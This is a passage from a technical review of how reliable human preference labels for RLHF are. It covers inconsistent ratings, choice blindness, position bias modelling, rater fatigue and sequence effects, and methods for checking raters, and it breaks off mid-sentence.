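Ghafouri's team found 44 cases in PRISM where a person gave the same response, to the same prompt and from the same model, scores at least 15 points apart. These are the dataset's clearest cases of inconsistent scoring, and the team sorted them into four categories.

| Category | Meaning | One person's scores | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no preference and answers because the task requires it | A standard greeting in reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
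| Constructed preference | The person forms a preference on the spot from whatever comes to mind | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | The person misreads the response or misunderstands the task | A response that only repeats the prompt: 47 and 1 | 4 |
| Genuine preference | The person has a real view, in this case an unsettled one | Agreement with a statement about people who lead insurrections: 63 and 85 | 1 |

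The idea of a non-attitude comes from the political scientist Philip Converse. In 1964 he reported that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave almost unrelated answers, which suggested that many had no opinion to report. Jon Krosnick, who studies survey methods, later wrote that people answer anyway because they want to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Offering "I don't know" as an option shifts the distribution of answers considerably.

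The idea of constructed preferences comes from psychology, where Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often build a preference when asked for one, using the considerations that seem relevant at the time. In a 1971 experiment, people chose one option over another but gave the rejected option the higher rating. Choosing and rating can bring different considerations to mind, which is another reason not to infer unstable choices from unstable ratings.

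The distinction between weak preferences and non-attitudes affects how a developer should use a label. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and that training on it can be defensible. They would exclude or downweight labels that come from non-attitudes, because those labels don't reflect a preference.

Sorting real cases into these categories was difficult because the researchers had to judge whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about a given exchange. They classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes and present this pattern as support for the taxonomy, but they had used content type to help assign the categories. Some of the swings might also come from comparison with other answers. PRISM users see several answers side by side, so someone might give a greeting 100 next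 to a worse one and much less next to a better one. The researchers selected the 44 cases for being inconsistent, so the 57% that they call non-attitudes is a share of the inconsistent cases, not of all repeated ratings.

The reworded prompts in PluriHarms provide a separate test. On the three pairs that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of raters' score pairs were more than 30 points apart. The share was 24% for two requests to manipulate a nuclear reactor, 22% for two questions about reverse-engineering an app, and 5% for two questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives. One person scored one reactor request 100 and the other 0. The researchers attribute such gaps to raters constructing their preferences from surface wording. The equivalence is debatable, though, because a reader could reasonably find a request to "rapidly increase reactivity" more alarming than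 one to "maximize reactor power output".

Inattention would explain these inconsistencies more simply. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks and are consistent on unambiguous items, and that it varies with wording and content. The difference between the reactor and Goldman Sachs prompts partly supports them. But the Goldman Sachs prompts received an average score of about 6, and raters can easily be consistent when the obvious answer is near the bottom of the scale.

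Their most striking example, a person who scored a greeting 10, 50 and 100, weakens their argument. A greeting is unambiguous, so those scores look much like the scores of someone who drags the slider without reading. Saravanan and colleagues showed that labels alone can't separate random answers from absent preferences. The difference matters because a developer can replace a careless rater, but even careful raters will give arbitrary answers to a question on which they have no opinion. Removing inconsistent raters can also shift the results, because in PluriHarms they gave lower harm scores on average.

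### When someone swaps the choice

Wu tested whether raters would notice if their choice was switched after they made it. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF. After half the comparisons, Wu showed them a new page with only the response they had chosen and asked them to justify the choice. In four of the 20 comparisons, however, the page showed the response they had rejected, under the words "You selected this response as the better one."

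Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% passed without comment. Thirty-nine of the 50 participants missed all four of their swaps. The rate was similar in the original experiments on choice blindness, the failure to notice that someone has replaced one's choice. People in those experiments chose between photographs of faces and missed 87% of the swaps.

The written justifications make the result less dramatic. Wu used language models to classify them. In 21% of the swaps, people praised something in the substituted response, which means they defended a choice they had not made. In 34.5%, they praised something in the response they had originally chosen, so they evidently remembered what they had liked and may not have read the new page closely. In another 35.5%, they wrote something too vague to trace to either response. Nine people who had not objected to any swap described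 the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards, so people who didn't object had not always failed to notice.

The experiment provides little evidence about the quality of the original choices, because people made them before the swap, with both responses in view. Someone with a firm and stable preference could still miss a substitution when the page shows a single response without its A or B label. Wu argues that people who notice a swap but don't object produce the same corrupted training signal as those who don't notice. But ordinary labelling involves no swap, so the platform records the choice the rater made. A repeat test would be needed to find out whether the participants would have made the same choices again, and Wu leaves that to future work.

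The original choices matched the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time, not far above guessing. This is a better clue to how reliable those choices were, though low agreement alone doesn't show that either group of raters was careless.

The experiment shows that written justifications are a poor check on whether raters chose carefully. Justifications for unnoticed swaps were indistinguishable in length and timing from those for real choices, so a developer who asks for explanations may get a fluent account of a choice the rater never made. The experiment also gives a reason to hide the first answer in a repeat test. Wu cites a study in which swapped choices between faces carried over into later choices. If raters can see what they supposedly chose last time, some may adopt it as their preference, which would raise repeat agreement without making their judgment more stable.

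## The order of the two responses

Shuffling the sides protects a repeat test from raters who favour one slot, such as the left or the first, but their habit still affects the labels. They may read the first response more carefully, remember the second one better, or fall back on a favourite side when they see no difference. (Earlier comparisons in a session can also sway a choice, which is a separate problem.)

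### Adding a slot to the model

The position effect b is the amount, in log odds, by which the favoured slot raises a response's chance of being chosen. If A's score exceeds B's by d, then

log odds of choosing A = d + b when A is in the favoured slot,
log odds of choosing A = d − b when B is.

Davidson and Beaver (1977) added an order effect to the Bradley–Terry model in this way. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula for language models that act as judges, with a separate b for each judge. The algebra is the same for human raters.

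Take a fairly close pair with d = 0.4. An unbiased rater chooses A 59.9% of the time.

| Position effect | A in the favoured slot | A in the other slot | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0 | 59.9% | 59.9% | 59.9% |
| b = 0.2 | 64.6% | 55.0% | 59.8% |
| b = 2 | 91.7% | 16.8% | 54.2% |

In the middle row, the log odds are 0.6 and 0.2. Their mean, 0.4, is the true difference, and half the gap between them, 0.2, is the position effect. In the bottom row, the log odds are 2.4 and −1.6, so the same calculation gives a true difference of 0.4 and a position effect of 2.

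The same b has the most effect when the two responses are close in quality. With b = 0.5, a rater picks the favoured slot 62% of the time when the responses are equally good. When an unbiased rater would pick the better response 90% of the time, the figure is only 55%, averaged over both orders. The share of choices that go to each slot therefore depends on how close the pairs are as well as on b.

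### What random order fixes

If a developer compares a new model with an old one and always puts the new model's response in the favoured slot, every comparison overstates the new model's lead by the position bias b. Collecting more comparisons in the same order doesn't reduce this error. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) shows that a developer can separate preference from position only by having the pair judged in both orders.

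Random order removes this systematic advantage because each response is equally likely to get the favoured slot. A reward model that scores one response at a time doesn't receive the slot as input, so it can't learn the habit directly. But a strong habit still adds noise to the labels. With b = 2, the average choice rate for A falls from 60% to 54%, and the log odds fall from 0.40 to 0.17. On this pair, about five labels from such a rater provide as much information about d as one label from an unbiased rater. If the developer has recorded the slot and knows b, about 2.2 labels are enough.

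Averaging over the two orders shrinks weak preferences proportionally more than clear ones, while coin-flip labels shrink clear preferences most. With b = 2, averaging cuts log odds of 0.40 by 58%, 2.20 by 46% and 4.39 by 29%. If A beats B by 2.20 and B beats C by 2.20, the averaged log odds are 1.19 for each pair but 3.11 for A against C, which is more than the sum of the two steps. Cai and colleagues prove that when b isn't zero, generally no set of scores fits such averages exactly. When b is small, the averages are close to what slightly smaller scores would produce, so a weak habit does little harm if the order is random.

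*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), which examines whether language models prefer text written by language models, gives a real example of this shrinkage in an LLM judge. Each pair was judged in both orders. When Llama 3.1 70B judged product descriptions it had written, position decided 72% of the items. Llama chose the model-written text in 83% of the items it decided the same way in both orders, but in only 63% of all trials.

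### Slot shares in human data

The simplest measurement is how often raters choose each position. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), which added direct comparisons to the HelpSteer2 ratings, Response 2 won 41.6% of tasks and Response 1 won 36.5%, a gap of 5.1 points. These are shares of tasks, each decided by combining several raters' answers. Most tasks had three to five raters, who could not call a tie. The researchers averaged the three most similar answers, rounded the result, and dropped the 10% of tasks where even those three were far apart. In the 22% of tasks that neither response won, the average rounded to zero.

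The researchers offer two explanations. Raters may favour the response they read last, or stronger models may have written Response 2 more often. Raters also scored each response separately for helpfulness, and Response 2 scored higher in 39.3% of tasks and Response 1 in 33.9%. This 5.4-point gap is slightly larger than the 5.1-point gap in the comparisons, which is consistent with Response 2 being better more often. But raters could see both responses when they gave the scores, so position could have affected those too. "Slightly better" verdicts account for 3.7 of the 5.1 points in the comparisons, as one would expect from either a position effect or a small difference in quality.

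Data from a larger successor make it less likely that raters generally prefer the last response. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports the mean preference in over 40,000 comparisons on a scale from −3 (Response 1 much better) to +3 (Response 2 much better).

| Data | Comparisons | Mean preference |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 9,125 | +0.065 |
| HelpSteer3, general | 18,638 | +0.030 |
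| HelpSteer3, science and mathematics | 4,918 | +0.023 |
| HelpSteer3, code | 8,857 | −0.128 |
| HelpSteer3, multilingual | 8,063 | +0.042 |
| HelpSteer3, all | 40,476 | −0.003 |

The team concludes that position bias is low because the means are small relative to the spread of individual answers. But the overall mean is near zero partly because the code comparisons lean towards Response 1 and the others lean towards Response 2. Chance would rarely push the mean for code further than about 0.04 from zero. Raters of code may have a different habit, or better models may have supplied Response 1 more often in the code comparisons. The team mentions uneven placement of the models as a possible cause, and the means can't rule it out.

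The same problem is more obvious in *PerSo* (2026), a study of how well language models understand persuasion. The correct answer was in the second slot in most of the items its human annotators saw, so the paper warns that how often they chose each slot partly reflects where the correct answers were.

Other recent measurements of human raters come from tasks with more than two options. In *PixelBench* (2026), ten raters with professional art backgrounds dragged 12 images at a time into order from best to worst. The correlation between an image's starting place and its final rank averaged 0.10 across raters and ranged from 0.02 to 0.21. Some of this correlation may come from raters leaving images where they started. In *The Hubble Image Similarity Project* (2025), reviewers chose the images most similar to a reference image, and favoured those displayed closer to it. The paper calls the effect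 statistically significant but small, and speculates that it arises when no option looks better than the others.

Raters can also have strong habits that the slot share doesn't show. If half the raters have b = 2 and the other half have b = −2, each slot wins half the time, even though every rater's labels are very noisy.

### Pairs shown in both orders

A more direct test is to show the same person the same pair twice, with the responses swapped. Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) did this in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* with 75 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker compared 15 pairs of answers to one question, judging each pair in both orders. The instructions told workers to open System A's answer before System B's, so swapping the answers also swapped the reading order.

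The reported order bias for human workers is 0.20. This is the average share of pairs on which a worker chose the same slot both times, counting only the slot where this happened more often. It amounts to an average of three of each worker's 15 pairs. The study doesn't report the share for the other slot, which could be anywhere from zero to 0.20, so workers changed their preferred response on between 20% and 40% of pairs. Choosing at random would give about 0.25 for each slot.

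The missing figure determines what the result means. If a rater's two answers are independent apart from the pair and the slots, the position-effect model gives

b = ½ ln(pairs where the rater chose the favoured slot twice / pairs where the rater chose the other slot twice).

The score differences cancel, so this works for any mix of close and clear pairs. If the other slot's share was also 0.20, then b = 0, and the workers' choices were unstable but showed no common slot preference. If it was 0.10, then b = 0.35. For GPT-4, the study reports both shares, 0.17 for the first slot and 0.06 for the second, which gives b = 0.52.

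The two shares also explain why slot shares and reversal tests give such different numbers. Over pairs judged in both orders, the gap between the slots' overall shares equals the share of pairs where the first slot won twice minus the share where the second did. A 5-point gap could therefore come from shares of 5% and 0%, or 25% and 20%. *HelpSteer2-Preference* calls its 5.1 points small next to the 25–75% that an earlier study found for GPT-4 and Claude, but figures for LLM judges often count all pairs where either slot won twice. By that count, *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) found rates of 24% to 53% in four more recent judges that had to pick a winner. The comparable human figure is the 20–40% from Koo's workers, which overlaps that range.

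*PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) found much steadier human verdicts. The study compared language models in ten Indian languages and repeated 10% of the comparisons with the responses swapped. On average, over 90% of the verdicts stayed the same. However, three people judged each comparison, with ties allowed, and the verdicts appear to be majority votes, which are steadier than individual choices. If each rater picks the better response 80% of the time, a single rater repeats a choice 68% of the time, while a majority of three does so 81% of the time. The result suggests that order rarely changed the majority verdict, but it is weak evidence about individual raters.

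### Separating order from ordinary instability

In repeat tests, even careful raters who favor neither position sometimes contradict their earlier choices. If the developer swaps the two responses between showings, a rater who contradicts an earlier choice picks the same position twice, which looks like an effect of order. So order does not explain all of these cases.

The proper baseline is the contradiction rate when the same comparison returns in the same order. For the pair with d = 0.4, the rates would be:

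| Position effect | Contradictions, same order | Contradictions, reversed order |
|---|---|---|
| b = 0 | 48.1% | 48.1% |
| b = 0.2 | 47.6% | 48.5% |
| b = 2 | 21.6% | 77.7% |

A rater with b = 0.2 contradicts themselves almost half the time when the order is reversed, but the slot accounts for less than one percentage point of those contradictions. With b = 2, it accounts for 56 points. The rater with b = 2 would also look unusually reliable in a repeat test that kept the order fixed.

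The excess in the last column equals the square of the gap between A's choice rates in the two orders. With b = 0.2 that gap is 9.6 points, so the excess is only 0.096², or about 0.009. A small position effect is therefore much easier to find by counting how often each slot wins in randomly ordered comparisons than by counting contradictions.

Neither Koo's study nor *PARIKSHA* reports a same-order baseline for its human raters. *Language Model Council* (2024) included same-order repeats, but its judges were LLMs. Each judged the same pair ten times in each order, with half the repetitions using a slightly reworded prompt. People would remember a pair shown that many times, so a study of human raters has to use many pairs and repeat each one only once.

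### Designing the data collection

A developer should randomise the order separately for each rater and each comparison, and save each response's slot with the label. If several people judge a pair, half should see each order. The usual chosen-and-rejected format discards the slot, which can't be recovered later. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) combines three human preference datasets and randomly assigns the labels A and B within each pair. That is reasonable for the paper's purpose, but in the combined file each slot will win close to 50% of the time, even if the original raters favoured one slot.

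The developer should also show a share of pairs again in the reversed order and another share in the same order. These repeats can measure b for a whole pool of raters. If raters choose the first slot twice on 120 of 1,000 reversed pairs and the second slot twice on 80, b is about 0.20, give or take 0.14. One rater with 20 reversed pairs might contradict themselves on only a handful, too few to estimate b for that rater. If raters can declare ties, the developer should count a move from a preference to a tie separately from a full reversal. The analysis should also group the two judgments of each pair. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), which has LLM judges compare research ideas in both orders, notes that treating the two as independent would double the apparent sample.

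Keeping only the pairs on which a rater chose the same response in both orders overstates preferences. With d = 0.4, an unbiased rater would choose A 60% of the time, but 69% of the kept pairs favour A, whatever the value of b. The log odds among the kept pairs are exactly 2d, so they must be halved to recover d.

Fitting b avoids discarding data. During training, the developer adds b to the score difference when the first response is on the rater's left, subtracts it when that response is on the right, and fits b along with the scores by minimizing the logistic loss. The reward model scores new responses without b. Cai and colleagues tested this kind of correction on LLM judges with only 5% of the judgments in the swapped order. A pooled fit that ignored both the judge and the order became much worse at predicting human choices, while the fits that included b remained stable. *LLM Comparative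 Assessment* (Liusie, Manakul and Gales, 2023) uses a simpler correction that multiplies a judge's odds by a constant until both slots win equally often. This correction needs the judge's probabilities, which human raters don't provide when they click on a response.

Each rater needs their own b because opposite habits cancel out when raters are pooled. The ordinary randomised comparisons give a rough estimate of it. With 100 comparisons, the margin of error is at least ±0.4, which is small enough to detect the bias of a rater with b = 2 but not one with b = 0.2. Pulling each estimate towards the pool's average reduces the error from small samples. A constant b also fits some raters badly. Someone who reads most comparisons and clicks left on the rest will sometimes choose the left response even when it is obviously worse, which is nearly impossible under the model unless b is very large.

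## Fatigue and carry-over during a session

Even when the responses within each comparison are shown in random order, a label can depend on whether the comparison comes fifth or five-hundredth. Four processes could cause this. Raters learn the task. They also tire, and may start settling for an acceptable answer instead of weighing the options, which survey researchers call satisficing. Recent items affect the next judgment, through contrast (a good answer makes the next one look worse) or carry-over (a high rating pulls the next one up). Finally, the pool of raters changes as some leave.

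| Process | Speed | Agreement | Runs of the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Rises early, then levels off | Rises early | Little change |
| Tiring | Rises if raters cut corners, otherwise falls | Falls, then recovers after rest | Longer if raters fall back on one answer |
| Contrast or carry-over | Little change | Falls if raters see items in different orders | Shorter with contrast, longer with carry-over |
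| Careless raters leaving | The pool's average changes, individuals don't | The pool's average rises | The pool's average moves towards that of careful raters |

If careless raters stay while careful ones leave, the effect in the last row reverses. Learning and satisficing both make raters faster, so speed alone can't distinguish them. *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (Räbiger, Saygın and Spiliopoulou, 2018) cites earlier studies in which labelling time dropped quickly and then levelled off, while labels became more reliable towards the end of a session.

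### Three raters over ten weeks

In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three students label the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana. The students' agreement, measured with a version of kappa that is 0 for random labels and 1 for perfect agreement, fell from 0.92 in the first of seven main batches to 0.60 in the last. With five possible labels, these scores mean that two raters agreed on about 94% of tweets in the first batch and 68% in the last.

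In this study, "autopilot" means applying the same label repeatedly without deliberation, which produces long runs of identical labels. The mean run grew from 1.4–1.5 labels in a short training batch to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches. The trend was clear for two of the three raters. Runs of five or more also became more common from the fifth batch, when agreement fell most steeply.

Run length doesn't measure deliberation, though. If someone drew labels at random in the proportions of the finished dataset (43% neutral, 42% negative, 15% positive), the mean run would be 1.6. The raters began slightly below that and ended slightly above it. A rater who considered every tweet but labeled 60% neutral, 30% negative and 10% positive would average 1.85.

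Most disagreements were between negative and neutral, so a change in where two raters drew the line between them could explain both the longer runs and the lower agreement. The paper's evidence on this explanation is inconsistent. It reports in one place that negative–neutral confusion grew in later batches, and in another that this confusion was stable while disagreement grew across all pairs of labels.

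Labelling speed did not predict agreement. The median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds to under 9, but most of the speed-up came before agreement dropped. The best predictor was how close together in time the three raters judged a tweet. Kappa was 0.98 for the 901 tweets that all three labelled within a minute of each other, and 0.65 for the 2,148 that they labelled more than a day apart.

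Abdulmumin and colleagues therefore recommend that all raters finish a batch within a short window, such as 48 hours. But the gaps were longest in the later batches, which overlapped with tests and end-of-semester work, so the effect of timing is hard to separate from everything else that changed. Three raters who stayed within a minute of each other over hundreds of tweets were probably working side by side. The software hid their labels from one another, but they could still have talked, which would have inflated the early agreement and made the later decline look worse than it was.

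### Thousands of workers over months

Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016) found in *A Glimpse Far into the Future* that quality stayed stable across about nine million labels from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Workers described parts of images, wrote questions and answers about images, or verified other workers' answers. The table covers people who completed at least 100 tasks, each containing several labels.

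| Work | People | Accuracy at start | Accuracy at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image descriptions | 657 | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Questions and answers | 128 | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Verification | 177 | 88.1% | 89.0% |

A worker's answer counted as accurate if it matched the majority vote of other workers. Individual workers' accuracy changed by only about three points on average, so the stable means aren't the result of large gains and losses cancelling out. The time to verify an item also fell by about 25%, from 4.5 to 3.4 seconds.

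Effort did decline in ways the accuracy score didn't measure. The share of distinct word pairs in workers' writing fell from 82.4% to 78.4% for descriptions and from 60.7% to 54.0% for questions. A few people ended up writing sentences that were true of almost any image. The researchers classed 7% of description writers and 2% of question writers as satisficers. This kind of shortcut would be harder to notice in preference data, where there is often no correct answer to check against.

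The people in the table supplied 66–95% of the labels, depending on the task, so the finding describes most of the data but not the people who left early. In a separate experiment, Hata and colleagues accepted work only from people who scored above a threshold on items with known answers. The threshold had no significant effect on accuracy, which averaged 93–95% whether the threshold was 70% or 96%. But a strict threshold changed who stayed. When workers could see their score and needed 96%, 200 of 267 stopped after falling below it.

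The two studies' results may differ because Mechanical Turk workers could stop when they were bored or tired, whereas the three students had a fixed set of tweets to finish alongside their courses. The tasks also differed. Raters' judgments of whether a picture shows a zebra with stripes are fairly stable, while where they draw the line between a neutral and a negative tweet can shift. With only three raters, a change in two of them is enough to lower the quality of the whole dataset.

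Neither study isolates fatigue within a session. Hata's team measured progress from each worker's first task to their last, often weeks or months later. A worker who tired every evening and recovered overnight would appear stable on that scale. The Setswana study compares batches, some of which took weeks.

### How earlier items affect later ones

In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2024), about 900 people each judged up to 50 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. Between the first and fiftieth tweet, the share labelled as hate speech fell by about 2.8 percentage points and the share labelled offensive by 4.5.

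The cause is unclear because everyone who judged a batch saw its tweets in the same order. Fatigue, learning or contrast with earlier tweets could each explain the trend. The trend is also less certain than it looks. The standard errors appear to treat all 44,550 labels as independent, although about 15 people judged each tweet at the same position. If two labels of the same tweet correlate at 0.3, for example, the standard errors should be 2.3 times as large, and the hate-speech trend would no longer be statistically significant.

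*Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) reports a more useful comparison from the same data. Some people answered both questions about each tweet before moving on, while others answered one question for all their tweets and then went through them again for the other. The researchers assigned people to these conditions at random, and every condition used the same tweets.

| Label | Tweet by tweet, asked first | Tweet by tweet, asked second | Separate passes, first pass | Separate passes, second pass |
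|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 29.6% | 28.2% | 33.5% | 31.8% |
| Offensive language | 58.5% | 58.8% | 59.0% | 54.4% |

When raters answered both questions on each tweet before moving on, asking about offensive language second made no difference. When they answered it in a second pass through the tweets, the share labelled offensive fell by 4.6 points. Differences between tweets can't explain that drop. It could come from fatigue, as Kern and colleagues suggest for a related result, or from raters having already read every tweet. For hate speech, the drop was about the same size in both arrangements, which points to question order instead. Question order also mattered in an earlier experiment by Beck's team, from 2022, in which raters labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second. That difference comes from the form's design, so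 it is not evidence about the effect of time spent working.

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, tested whether a rater's answer predicts their next one. They modelled each label using the rater's previous label and controlled for an expert's answer, so that any remaining link would reflect the sequence. In one task, which resembles a preference comparison, workers read about two events and picked which happened first. Among the more accurate workers, the coefficient on the previous answer was −0.57 in log odds. On an otherwise even item, this could mean that a worker gives an answer 57% of the time after giving the opposite answer, and 43% of the time after giving the same one. The researchers suggest two possible explanations, contrast with the previous item and the gambler's fallacy, which is the belief that a different outcome is "due".

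Ratings of translations showed carry-over. A translation scored 0.18 standard deviations higher after a good one than after a bad one. Averaging the ratings of 15 workers reduced the gap only to 0.12, because they had all seen the translations in the same order. Among good workers, the carry-over shrank by about two thirds between the first and last third of a 100-item task, as one would expect if they were learning to use the scale. Among workers whose ratings the researchers had rejected, the carry-over was much stronger and did not shrink.

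In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025), one rater recalled in an interview that after several subjective texts in a row, they felt they had begun looking for signs of objectivity and rated the next texts as more objective. The researchers did not measure this effect.

### What is missing for preference comparisons

Few studies appear to have measured fatigue in pairwise preference labels directly. Du (2025), in *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation*, reports that quality fell by 0.08 an hour when raters made binary choices, 0.06 when they used a five-point scale and 0.03 when they used sliders for support and opposition. Each group had only five raters. Du doesn't define the quality measure or the length of a session, so these figures can't be converted into a flip rate.

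Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, likewise describe the direct evidence from preference ranking as limited, and note that datasets usually omit time on task and breaks. They hypothesise, without presenting data, that prolonged distressing work makes raters favour responses that offer immediate emotional validation. In their illustrative example, 20% of labels come from strained raters whose choices have shifted by 15 percentage points, which shifts the overall choice rate by 3 points. If raters would otherwise split evenly between two responses, that adds 0.12 to the log odds. Unlike random errors, a shared shift doesn't cancel out over many raters.

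Sequence effects may also work differently in comparisons than in ratings. If an excellent answer makes the next two responses look worse by the same amount, the choice between them doesn't change. But a rater who has just read several long-winded answers might penalise the longer response in the next pair. Randomising the positions of the two responses wouldn't remove that effect, because it depends on length rather than position.

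### Checking runs and speed

Preference data have one advantage over sentiment labels: random slots give a known baseline for runs. A careful rater with no position effect or sequence effect chooses each slot half the time, whatever the quality of the responses, so the mean run in one slot is 2. Over n comparisons, the expected number of runs of at least k choices is

(n − k + 2) / 2^k.

For 500 comparisons and runs of ten or more, this gives an expected 492/1,024 runs per rater, or about 0.5. More than a third of careful raters would have at least one such run, so a fixed cut-off of ten would flag them. That share would be higher among raters who complete more comparisons.

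| Comparisons | Expected runs of ten or more | Shortest cut-off with at most 0.01 expected false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.09 | 14 |
| 500 | 0.48 | 16 |
| 5,000 | 4.9 | 19 |

The cut-off rises by about one each time the number of comparisons doubles. Contrast can lower the baseline. If a rater chose the same slot as in the previous comparison only 43% of the time, as the event-ordering coefficient might suggest, the mean run length would be about 1.75.

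This check catches a rater who stops reading and clicks left for the last 50 comparisons, but not one who clicks at random, whose runs look the same as a careful rater's. It is also poor at detecting scattered lapses. A rater who reads 80% of comparisons and clicks left on the rest, at random moments, has a mean run of only 2.08, well within the normal range for 500 comparisons. Counting left and right choices would reveal the problem, because this rater chooses left 60% of the time.

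Speed is useful mainly for identifying choices made too fast for the rater to have read the responses. The two necklace answers described earlier total 409 words, which take about 100 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. A rater who chooses in five seconds can't have read both in full, though a rater may reasonably stop early when one response is obviously bad. If raters still take long enough to read the responses, speeding up is weak evidence of carelessness, because Hata's workers sped up without losing accuracy.

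### Separating tiredness from difficult items

If harder comparisons come later, agreement will fall even among raters who never tire. The developer should give each rater a separate random order, which spreads difficult items evenly over the session. Mathur and colleagues recommend the same step because it turns shared sequence effects into noise that averages out. *SIPO* (2025), which presents a method for training image generators, describes a collection of 200 comparisons with a separate random order for each group of raters rather than for each rater, so people in the same group could still share a sequence effect.

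The next step is to repeat some comparisons within the early part of the session and others within the late part. The developer assigns comparisons to the two sets at random and keeps the gap between showings the same. With independent lapses, the earlier formula for repeat agreement is 1/2 + η²(1 − δ)/2. Here η is attentiveness and δ is the chance that a careful rater's second label is a fresh guess, which still matches the first label half the time. Provided δ stays constant,

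late η / early η = √[(late agreement − 1/2) / (early agreement − 1/2)].

Suppose repeat agreement is 80% early in the session and 70% late, which is 0.30 and 0.20 above the 50% expected by chance. The ratio of late to early attentiveness is √(0.20/0.30), or 0.82, so attentiveness has fallen by 18%. Reliably detecting a drop of this size takes roughly 300 repeats in each part of the session, which is impractical for one person but practical for a pool of 30 raters who each do ten per part.

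Logs should record when each comparison appeared, when the rater chose, and when they took a break. A change in a rater's choices that disappears after a break would suggest tiredness, while one that lasts would suggest learning or a new standard. The analysis should compare each rater's late work with their own early work, so that the loss of less consistent raters isn't mistaken for improvement. It should also report how many raters left and how consistent they had been, since those who stay may be the least prone to tiring.

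### Session limits, breaks and pay per item

None of these studies tested session limits, so there is no sound basis for setting a particular number of hours or comparisons. Very short sessions may increase carry-over, which was strongest at the start among good translation raters. If raters have to readjust each session, shorter sessions would put more of their work in that early phase.

Breaks are sensible and easy to add, but letting raters choose their own may not be enough. Hata and colleagues cite research in which people misjudged how much rest they needed and performed worse after a break. They also cite a study in which motivation affected fatigue more than total hours worked did.

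Pay per item rewards speed. At a fixed price, the fall from 4.5 to 3.4 seconds per verification would raise hourly earnings by about 32%. Yet accuracy held steady in Hata's study, which paid per task, while the Setswana raters received an hourly rate and their agreement fell. The studies differ in too many ways to show that either form of payment is better, but hourly pay clearly doesn't guarantee stable labels. (Paying according to tested quality is a separate question.)

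To test a session limit, a developer can randomly assign raters to one-hour or two-hour sessions, with or without a scheduled break, and compare how consistently they judge repeated items late in the session. The same experiment can compare hourly pay with pay per item, if expected earnings are equal and raters know the terms before they start.

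## Checking raters and paying for careful work

A rater paid by the hour or by the item earns as much for a random choice as for a considered one unless someone checks the work. Scale AI hires contractors to produce training data for AI developers. Futurism, citing internal documents obtained by *Inc*, reports that contractors flooded one of Scale AI's projects for Google with "spam" between March 2023 and April 2024. The spam included gibberish, false information and GPT-generated text, and in many cases the contractors still got paid. These are examples of bad writing, so they don't show the flip rate for comparisons.

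Checks meant to catch careless raters can also remove careful ones, and a developer needs to limit those mistakes. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes publicly accessible documents that labelled some contractors as "cheating" and listed others whom the company had "mistakenly banned".

### Four kinds of check

In an instructed check, the developer tells the rater which option to select. A golden question is an unmarked comparison with a near-certain answer. In an expert audit, an expert judges a sample of the rater's comparisons, and the developer counts how often the two agree. A hidden repeat is a comparison the rater has already judged.

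| Check | What it detects | How a careless rater can pass | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed check | Not reading the item at all | Look for the instruction and skim everything else | A label with no other use |
| Golden question | Missing a difference that nearly everyone sees | Skim, or learn the answers from other raters | Finding new questions and replacing old ones |
| Expert audit | Choosing differently from the expert | Guess what the expert likes | The expert's time on every item |
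| Hidden repeat | Choosing differently the second time | Follow a fixed rule, or remember the first answer | One extra label per repeat |

Instructed checks are the easiest to add. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), a study in which people labelled posts about well-being, included three checks in every batch of 30 posts and discarded the batch's labels if the participant failed two of them. On comparisons with two options, this rule would keep half of the raters who guess on every item, since a guesser passes each check half the time. It would keep 97% of those who guess on a fifth of items.

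More checks would help with raters who treat them like any other item. But an instructed check is easy to recognise, and a rater can pass it by reading only one sentence.

### How many items a check needs

In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues compare expert audits with hidden repeats. If a rater has attentiveness η, then

agreement with an expert = (1 + cη)/2,

where c measures how clear the preferences are and how far the expert shares them. It is the average of 4(p − 1/2)(q − 1/2), where p is the probability that a careful rater chooses A and q is the probability that the expert does. If both always choose the same response, c is 1. If either has no preference on any pair, c is 0. If both pick the better response 77% of the time, c is about 0.3, and even a fully attentive rater agrees with the expert on only 65% of comparisons.

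For hidden repeats, the formula from earlier applies:

agreement with oneself = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2,

where δ is the chance that a careful rater's second label is a fresh guess.

Suppose a developer wants to tell a fully attentive rater (η = 1) from one who flips a coin on a fifth of comparisons (η = 0.8), with a 5% chance of error each way. If the two raters' expected agreement rates are a and b, the number of items needed is about

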